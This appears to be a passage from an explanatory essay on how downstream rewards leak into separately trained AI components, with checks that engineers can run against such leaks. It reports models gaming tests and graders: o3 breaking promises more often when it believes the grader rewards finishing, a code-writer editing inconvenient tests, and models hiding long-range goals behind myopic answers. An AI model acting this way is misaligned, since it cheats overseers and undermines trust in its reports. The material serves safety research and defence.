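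With ordinary gradient training, the learners almost never failed either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, weights included, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. It ranks learners only by their performance on the last of those T steps. With this addition, large populations often failed both tests, and shorter intervals made failure more likely because they allowed more rounds of selection.

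Populations failed even with T = 1, when the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is already getting the benefit. An agent that switches to defection earns 0.5 once and −0.5 on each later step, while a steady cooperator earns 0 on every step. Similarly, a single measurement of today's pass rate can favour a test-writer for habits that its tests trained into the code-writer months ago.

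Two further experiments separated this correlation from a longer time horizon. In one, the outer loop was a policy gradient on the total reward over the last T steps, and agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. The other had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Even with a discount factor of zero, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

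The reward table explains how this can happen. Let ρ be the share of an action's past uses that came straight after the same action. The average rewards are then

cooperate: −(1 − ρ)

defect: 0.5 − ρ.

Cooperation looks better whenever ρ is above 0.75, although defection is always better on the current step. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers arranged a favourable start. But the cases where it learned to cooperate show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't quite guarantee myopic behaviour.

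The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that invests in one environment leaves the benefit to the next learner, so selection no longer favours the investor. In both problems this reduced failures to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and T = 1 the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run with context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

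Context swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation of a news service. The recommender only had to predict clicks, but showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and changed which users came back. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift, and it hampered learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the user populations grow apart and each needs a different recommender.

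The company could try context swapping by rotating ten test-writers among ten code-writers. In the earlier example, tests from set C taught the code-writer something that raised its reward on later jobs. Rotation would pass this gain to a different test-writer, so set C would lose its advantage. But the gains from set B and from easy tests come on the job the tests are written for, so rotation can't remove them.

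### Learning from the jobs that succeeded

Engineers often retrain a model on its own past outputs after discarding the bad ones. Suppose the company trains its next test-writer to imitate the tests from earlier jobs, but drops every job whose code failed. Code passes 90% of easy sets and 30% of demanding ones, so the filter keeps three times as large a share of the easy sets. The odds of easy tests triple with every round of retraining:

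p: 50% → 75% → 90% → 96%.

Filtering is faster than selecting among ten copies because each job now provides separate information. It is also equivalent to an outcome reward, since imitation raises the probability of every example in the training set. Keeping a job amounts to giving its tests a reward of 1, and dropping it amounts to a reward of 0. The average update is E[R₂ ∇log π₁], which is the part of outcome training that isolation was meant to remove, even though the training code contains only an imitation loss.

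The training data may be filtered by accident, as when customers delete failed projects or engineers clear broken runs from the logs. The code-writer can also change the data directly, for example if it edits inconvenient tests during a job and the company saves the edited version. A stop-gradient prevents neither. Freezing the test-writer protects the current version, but a successor trained on this data would still be affected.

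The company can avoid this leak by saving the test-writer's original output from every job before the code-writer runs. It can still discard tests with wrong answers, because checking the answers doesn't require the program. If the failed jobs are already gone, it can weight each remaining set of tests by one over the pass rate for sets of its kind. In the example, easy sets get a weight of 1/0.9 and demanding ones 1/0.3, which restores the original half-and-half mixture. This works only if the company already knows which features of the tests affect the pass rate.

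### Shared weights and repeated retraining

When one model does both jobs, as in MONA's language-model experiments, training it to write code also changes how it writes tests. Let g₂ be the direction in which a code-writing update moves the shared weights and η the step size. The probability of easy tests then changes by about

η g₂ · ∇p,

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Unlike selection, this leak has no built-in preference for easy tests, and an update could make the tests harder. The danger is that the model learns something general while coding, such as satisfying whatever checks its work, and applies it when writing tests.

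Using a separate model for each component closes this leak. An alternative that uses fewer resources is to freeze a shared base model and give each component a small set of extra weights, trained only on that component's score. The base model must then predate any joint training, or it will already carry the effects of that training.

Repeated retraining can cause a leak even when the components are separate models. Suppose that one time in five, isolated training produces a test-writer that writes mostly easy tests, and its system passes 85% of jobs. The rest of the time, it produces one that writes mostly demanding tests, and its system passes 50%. If the company retrains from scratch whenever the pass rate is below 70%, it will continue until it gets a test-writer that writes mostly easy tests, which takes five attempts on average. This happens even though the company isolates every run,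 freezes every version and never compares two versions side by side. To avoid this, the company can fix the retraining dates in advance and accept any version that meets a local standard.

Customers can do the same thing without any retraining. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a line of copies in which people keep or discard each copy according to what it does. All the copies face the same conditions at once, so the line dies out if every copy does what people happen not to reward. Suppose customers keep only test-writers with demanding tests in 30% of quarters and only those with easy tests in the rest. If a share f of the copies writes demanding tests, the line's long-run growth depends on

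0.3 log f + 0.7 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.3. The most successful line therefore writes both kinds of test, in proportion to how often customers want each, while a line that always wrote easy tests would do better in most quarters and disappear in the first strict one. Isolated training produces neither pattern by itself.

### Revising the local objective until the system improves

Engineers rarely write a good local objective on the first try. Suppose the test-writer scores one point for correct tests plus w times the share of faulty programs the tests catch. With the earlier figures of 0.5 for easy sets and 0.8 for demanding ones, the slope is −0.3w p(1 − p). The engineers start with w = 1, see the pass rate fall and decide that the tests are too fussy. They lower w to 0.5 and then to 0, and the pass rate stops falling. Someone then adds a 0.2 bonus for simple, readable tests,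 and easy sets usually earn it. The slope is now positive, so training produces easy tests.

Although each change sounds reasonable and the pass rate never appears in the objective, the engineers have been searching for an objective that raises it. They are bringing downstream training into a local loss by hand, as SOLO's copied readout does automatically. Local-learning researchers also tune their objectives by the whole network's accuracy, which is harmless when a module can't change the right answer. It matters for the company because the test-writer helps determine what counts as passing.

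The company could require engineers to name a fault visible in the tests themselves, such as a wrong expected output, before each revision, and assign the revision to someone who hasn't seen the pass rate. The drawback is that engineers often discover that a local objective is missing something when the system performs poorly. Allowing a few deliberate revisions based on trusted tests is probably better than a complete ban, provided the company records them as exceptions to isolation.

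### Isolation doesn't install indifference

If the company closes all these leaks, training gives the test-writer no reward for steering the code-writer, but this doesn't necessarily make the test-writer indifferent to what the code-writer does. Demski points out in *Partial Agency* that a selection process can neither reward nor penalize the use of some channel of influence and still produce agents that use it.

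A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes the difference clearer. In its simplest form, selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If the trait is writing easy tests, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward of easy tests − average reward of demanding tests).

The slopes in the earlier examples all have this form. When the two rewards are equal, the covariance is zero and the trait does not change. A test-writer that starts with 80% easy tests will therefore still write about 80% easy tests after perfectly isolated training on correctness alone.

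The equation also shows how a trait can spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. Traits still became more common during training if they correlated positively with reward, and rarer if they correlated negatively.

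Easy tests could spread in this way. The earlier examples assumed that easy and demanding tests are equally likely to be correct, but the right answer to a demanding test is harder to work out. If 95% of easy sets and 80% of demanding sets are fully correct, the slope is 0.15 p(1 − p), a quarter of the slope from training on the pass rate. The test-writer then drifts towards tests that the code-writer passes more easily, even without a leak. Rewarding tests for catching faulty programs would counter this, as would comparing each set only with others of similar difficulty.

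Models also learn habits in pretraining. People usually write tests that they expect their code to pass, and a language model trained on their work may have learned to do the same. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

Initial habits also have an advantage in later training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. For example, if a behaviour appears in a fraction p of outputs, the same difference in reward can change p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of all outputs and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them, so the common behaviour changes about 25 times as fast. But the field lacks a principled account of how training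 history shapes behaviour in new situations, so Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

The best counterevidence is MONA's grid experiment, in which training with MONA removed a network's initial tendency to block the camera. So isolated training can undo a harmful disposition, at least in a small network with a simple task.

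The Price equation suggests why this worked. The approval came from the best honest strategy, so a move towards blocking the camera earned less than a move towards the hole. Blocking the camera therefore had a negative covariance with the local score. MONA's test-writing experiment had no such penalty, because ten copies of one correct test earned full marks. If the model had started with the habit of copying tests, MONA would have given it no incentive to stop. Unlearning requires a local score that penalises the old behaviour, and blocking the downstream reward doesn't add that penalty.

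Demski still expects selection to produce agents that ignore some channels by default, because learning depends on doing similar things repeatedly and getting feedback each time. The exception is a model that develops a goal and plans towards it. One coherent structure then gets credit both for making a later task easier and for doing well on it, and simpler patterns can't easily displace it. Such a model could also give myopic answers throughout training while having longer-range goals.

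### Does local scoring teach a component to seek its score?

A component trained on a local score might learn the task, or it might learn to look for whatever raises the score. Højmark and colleagues measure the second possibility. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. (A grader is the automated process that scores its work.)

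When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows the developers, because both behave alike. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then faces a coding task that it can finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

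They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The model also increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding evaluations that used neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and developers, which suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. Both early figures were well below the rate before the researchers added the documents, so the documents may themselves have made honesty more prominent.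 The gaps are therefore more informative than the individual figures.

Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in held-out evaluations. This matters for components that share weights, because what a model learns from cheating on one task can affect its behaviour on others.

None of these models trained in isolation, so the results are only indirect evidence about local scoring. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should emerge. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If r is the share that do, its growth in the simplest case is proportional to

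r(1 − r) × (their average reward − the average reward of the others).

Attempts with and without reasoning about reward both improve with practice, so ordinary task skills can remove the advantage of that reasoning. Training on many tasks can preserve the advantage if the habit of thinking about reward carries over between tasks. Suppose each task passes on a tenth of its push toward this habit to every other task. With 101 tasks, the push in each is 11 times as strong as it would be with one task alone. The author therefore predicts that more varied training will produce more reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the task skills. The author considers several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, and one commenter objected that it omits the drawbacks of the extra reasoning.

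On this account, a test-writer trained from scratch on one narrow rubric should have little need to think about its grader, because it can learn directly what the rubric rewards. But a company is more likely to start from a general model that has already been through varied reinforcement learning. That model may already seek reward, in which case the local score becomes a new target. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several training pipelines. Comparing those measurements with and without isolation would answer the question more directly than any experiment so far.

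### Whether a local score-seeker is safe

A component that cares only about its local score would in some ways be what the designer wanted. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares a model that seeks the reward for a whole episode with one that seeks only the credit for its current action. It suggests that developers could deliberately produce the second kind using MONA. Such a model might be safer because taking over the world with a single action is almost impossible, and because colluding across separate actions might be harder, though the author puts little weight on this second reason.

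The safety of such a component depends on what it believes about its score. If a score-seeking test-writer comes to believe that reviewers secretly check the pass rate, it has a reason to write easy tests even if no reviewer checks. The o3 results show that false beliefs of this kind can greatly change behaviour. Redwood Research proposes using this dependence. Developers would train the model with approval, then set the approval to zero for real work and tell the model so, and it would begin to pursue the reward for the whole task. That would recover capability, but it also means a change in belief, with little or no retraining, could undo the isolation.

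Leaks could also change the component's goal. If the company chooses which versions to keep by their pass rate, a version whose goal is to survive selection will do better than one whose goal is high marks from its reviewer. Redwood Research calls the first kind an influence-seeker, because it will give up current reward to keep its influence on later behaviour. There is no evidence that selecting among a few checkpoints produces such a sophisticated goal, and selection carries so little information that this is unlikely unless the model already tends toward that goal.

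### Long-term goals from short-sighted parts

A system can pursue a long-term goal even if all its components are myopic. MONA depends on this, since the overseer supplies the foresight and the agent only has to take each approved step. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Ngo raises the same possibility as an objection, arguing that good enough approval brings long-range planning back. It matters where the long-term goal comes from and whether anyone chose it.

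A part of the system that nobody trained can lead an isolated component to serve downstream outcomes. Suppose the test-writer and the code-writer are both frozen, and the test-writer reads a few past jobs from a shared archive before it starts. A simple script saves each job whose code passes. If the test-writer imitates the mixture of tests it reads, the odds of easy tests triple each time new jobs replace the archive, as they did when the company retrained on successful jobs. The system's pass rate rises steadily, although no weights change and each component only performs its own step. Testing the two models separately would not reveal the problem. The company can fix it by archiving jobs regardless of their result.

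Components that share a score can also behave together like one far-sighted agent. Redwood Research notes that when the credit for every action equals the final reward, choosing each action only to maximize its own credit still favors coordination. Giving components different local scores prevents this automatic agreement, but long-term effects can still arise through an archive, a reviewer or the company's own decisions, so a designer has to examine the whole loop as well as each component's objective.

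### Checks a builder can run

The quickest check is a zero-gradient test, in which the engineer runs one batch, backpropagates only the downstream loss and confirms that every upstream weight has a gradient of exactly zero. In the earlier two-weight example, the gradient of the final loss on θ should change from −18 to 0. The engineer should also remove the stop-gradient once and confirm that the gradient returns to −18, which shows that the test can detect a leak.

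Text interfaces need a different test, because the gradient across them is zero whether or not the downstream reward leaks. The engineer can save one batch, replace all the downstream rewards with random numbers and repeat the upstream update with the same random seed. The resulting weights should match those from the original update bit for bit. This test detects a final reward that enters the update through the return, the critic or a group average.

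It also detects a leak that the gradient test misses. Engineers often limit the size of an update by scaling down all the gradients together when their combined length exceeds a threshold. In the two-weight example, the isolated upstream gradient is 2 and the downstream gradient is −12, so their combined length is about 12.2. With a threshold of 1, the upstream gradient shrinks to 0.16. If the downstream component had already learned its task and had a gradient of 0, the upstream gradient would shrink only to 1. So downstream results change how fast the upstream component learns, though not the direction of that step. Scaling each component's gradient separately removes this leak.

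Neither test covers decisions people make between training runs, so the company also needs to audit its selection criteria. For every choice that affected the test-writer, the auditor records the number of options, the measure used to choose between them and whether that measure depended on the code-writer. Adding up the base-2 logarithms of the option counts gives an upper limit, in bits, on the information about the code-writer that reached the test-writer through these choices. Three rounds of choosing the best of ten copies, one choice among eight learning rates and four yes-or-no revisions of the objective add up to about 17 bits. Filtering 10,000 jobs by whether the code passed could convey nearly 10,000 bits, so the auditor should look at the training data first.

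Krueger and colleagues also recommend their small problems for diagnosing training methods. The company could run its entire procedure, including checkpoint selection, on the prisoner's dilemma before using it on the test-writer. If the agents learn to cooperate, something in the procedure is rewarding them for later results.

The most complete check is to swap the downstream component and repeat the whole process. The company trains the test-writer several times alongside its usual code-writer and several times alongside one that behaves very differently, such as one that does better with demanding tests. It keeps the same rules for filtering, selection and retraining in both cases. If the isolation works, the two groups of test-writers should write equally demanding tests. A third group trained on the pass rate shows whether the swap is large enough to matter.

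This takes many runs, because test-writers also differ from one random seed to another. If the share of easy tests varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the company could miss a leak that shifts the share by 3 or 4 points.

The swap can't reveal inherited habits either, because both groups start from the same pretrained model. To look for them, the company can keep the trained test-writer fixed and change only what it is told about the code-writer, for example that it struggles with empty lists. A test-writer that then leaves out empty lists is adapting its tests to help the code pass. Using Højmark and colleagues' method, the company could also train two copies of the test-writer on documents that give opposite accounts of whether reviewers look at the pass rate, then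 compare the tests they write. If the copy that believes reviewers look at it writes easier tests, the test-writer's restraint depends on what it believes about its reviewers.
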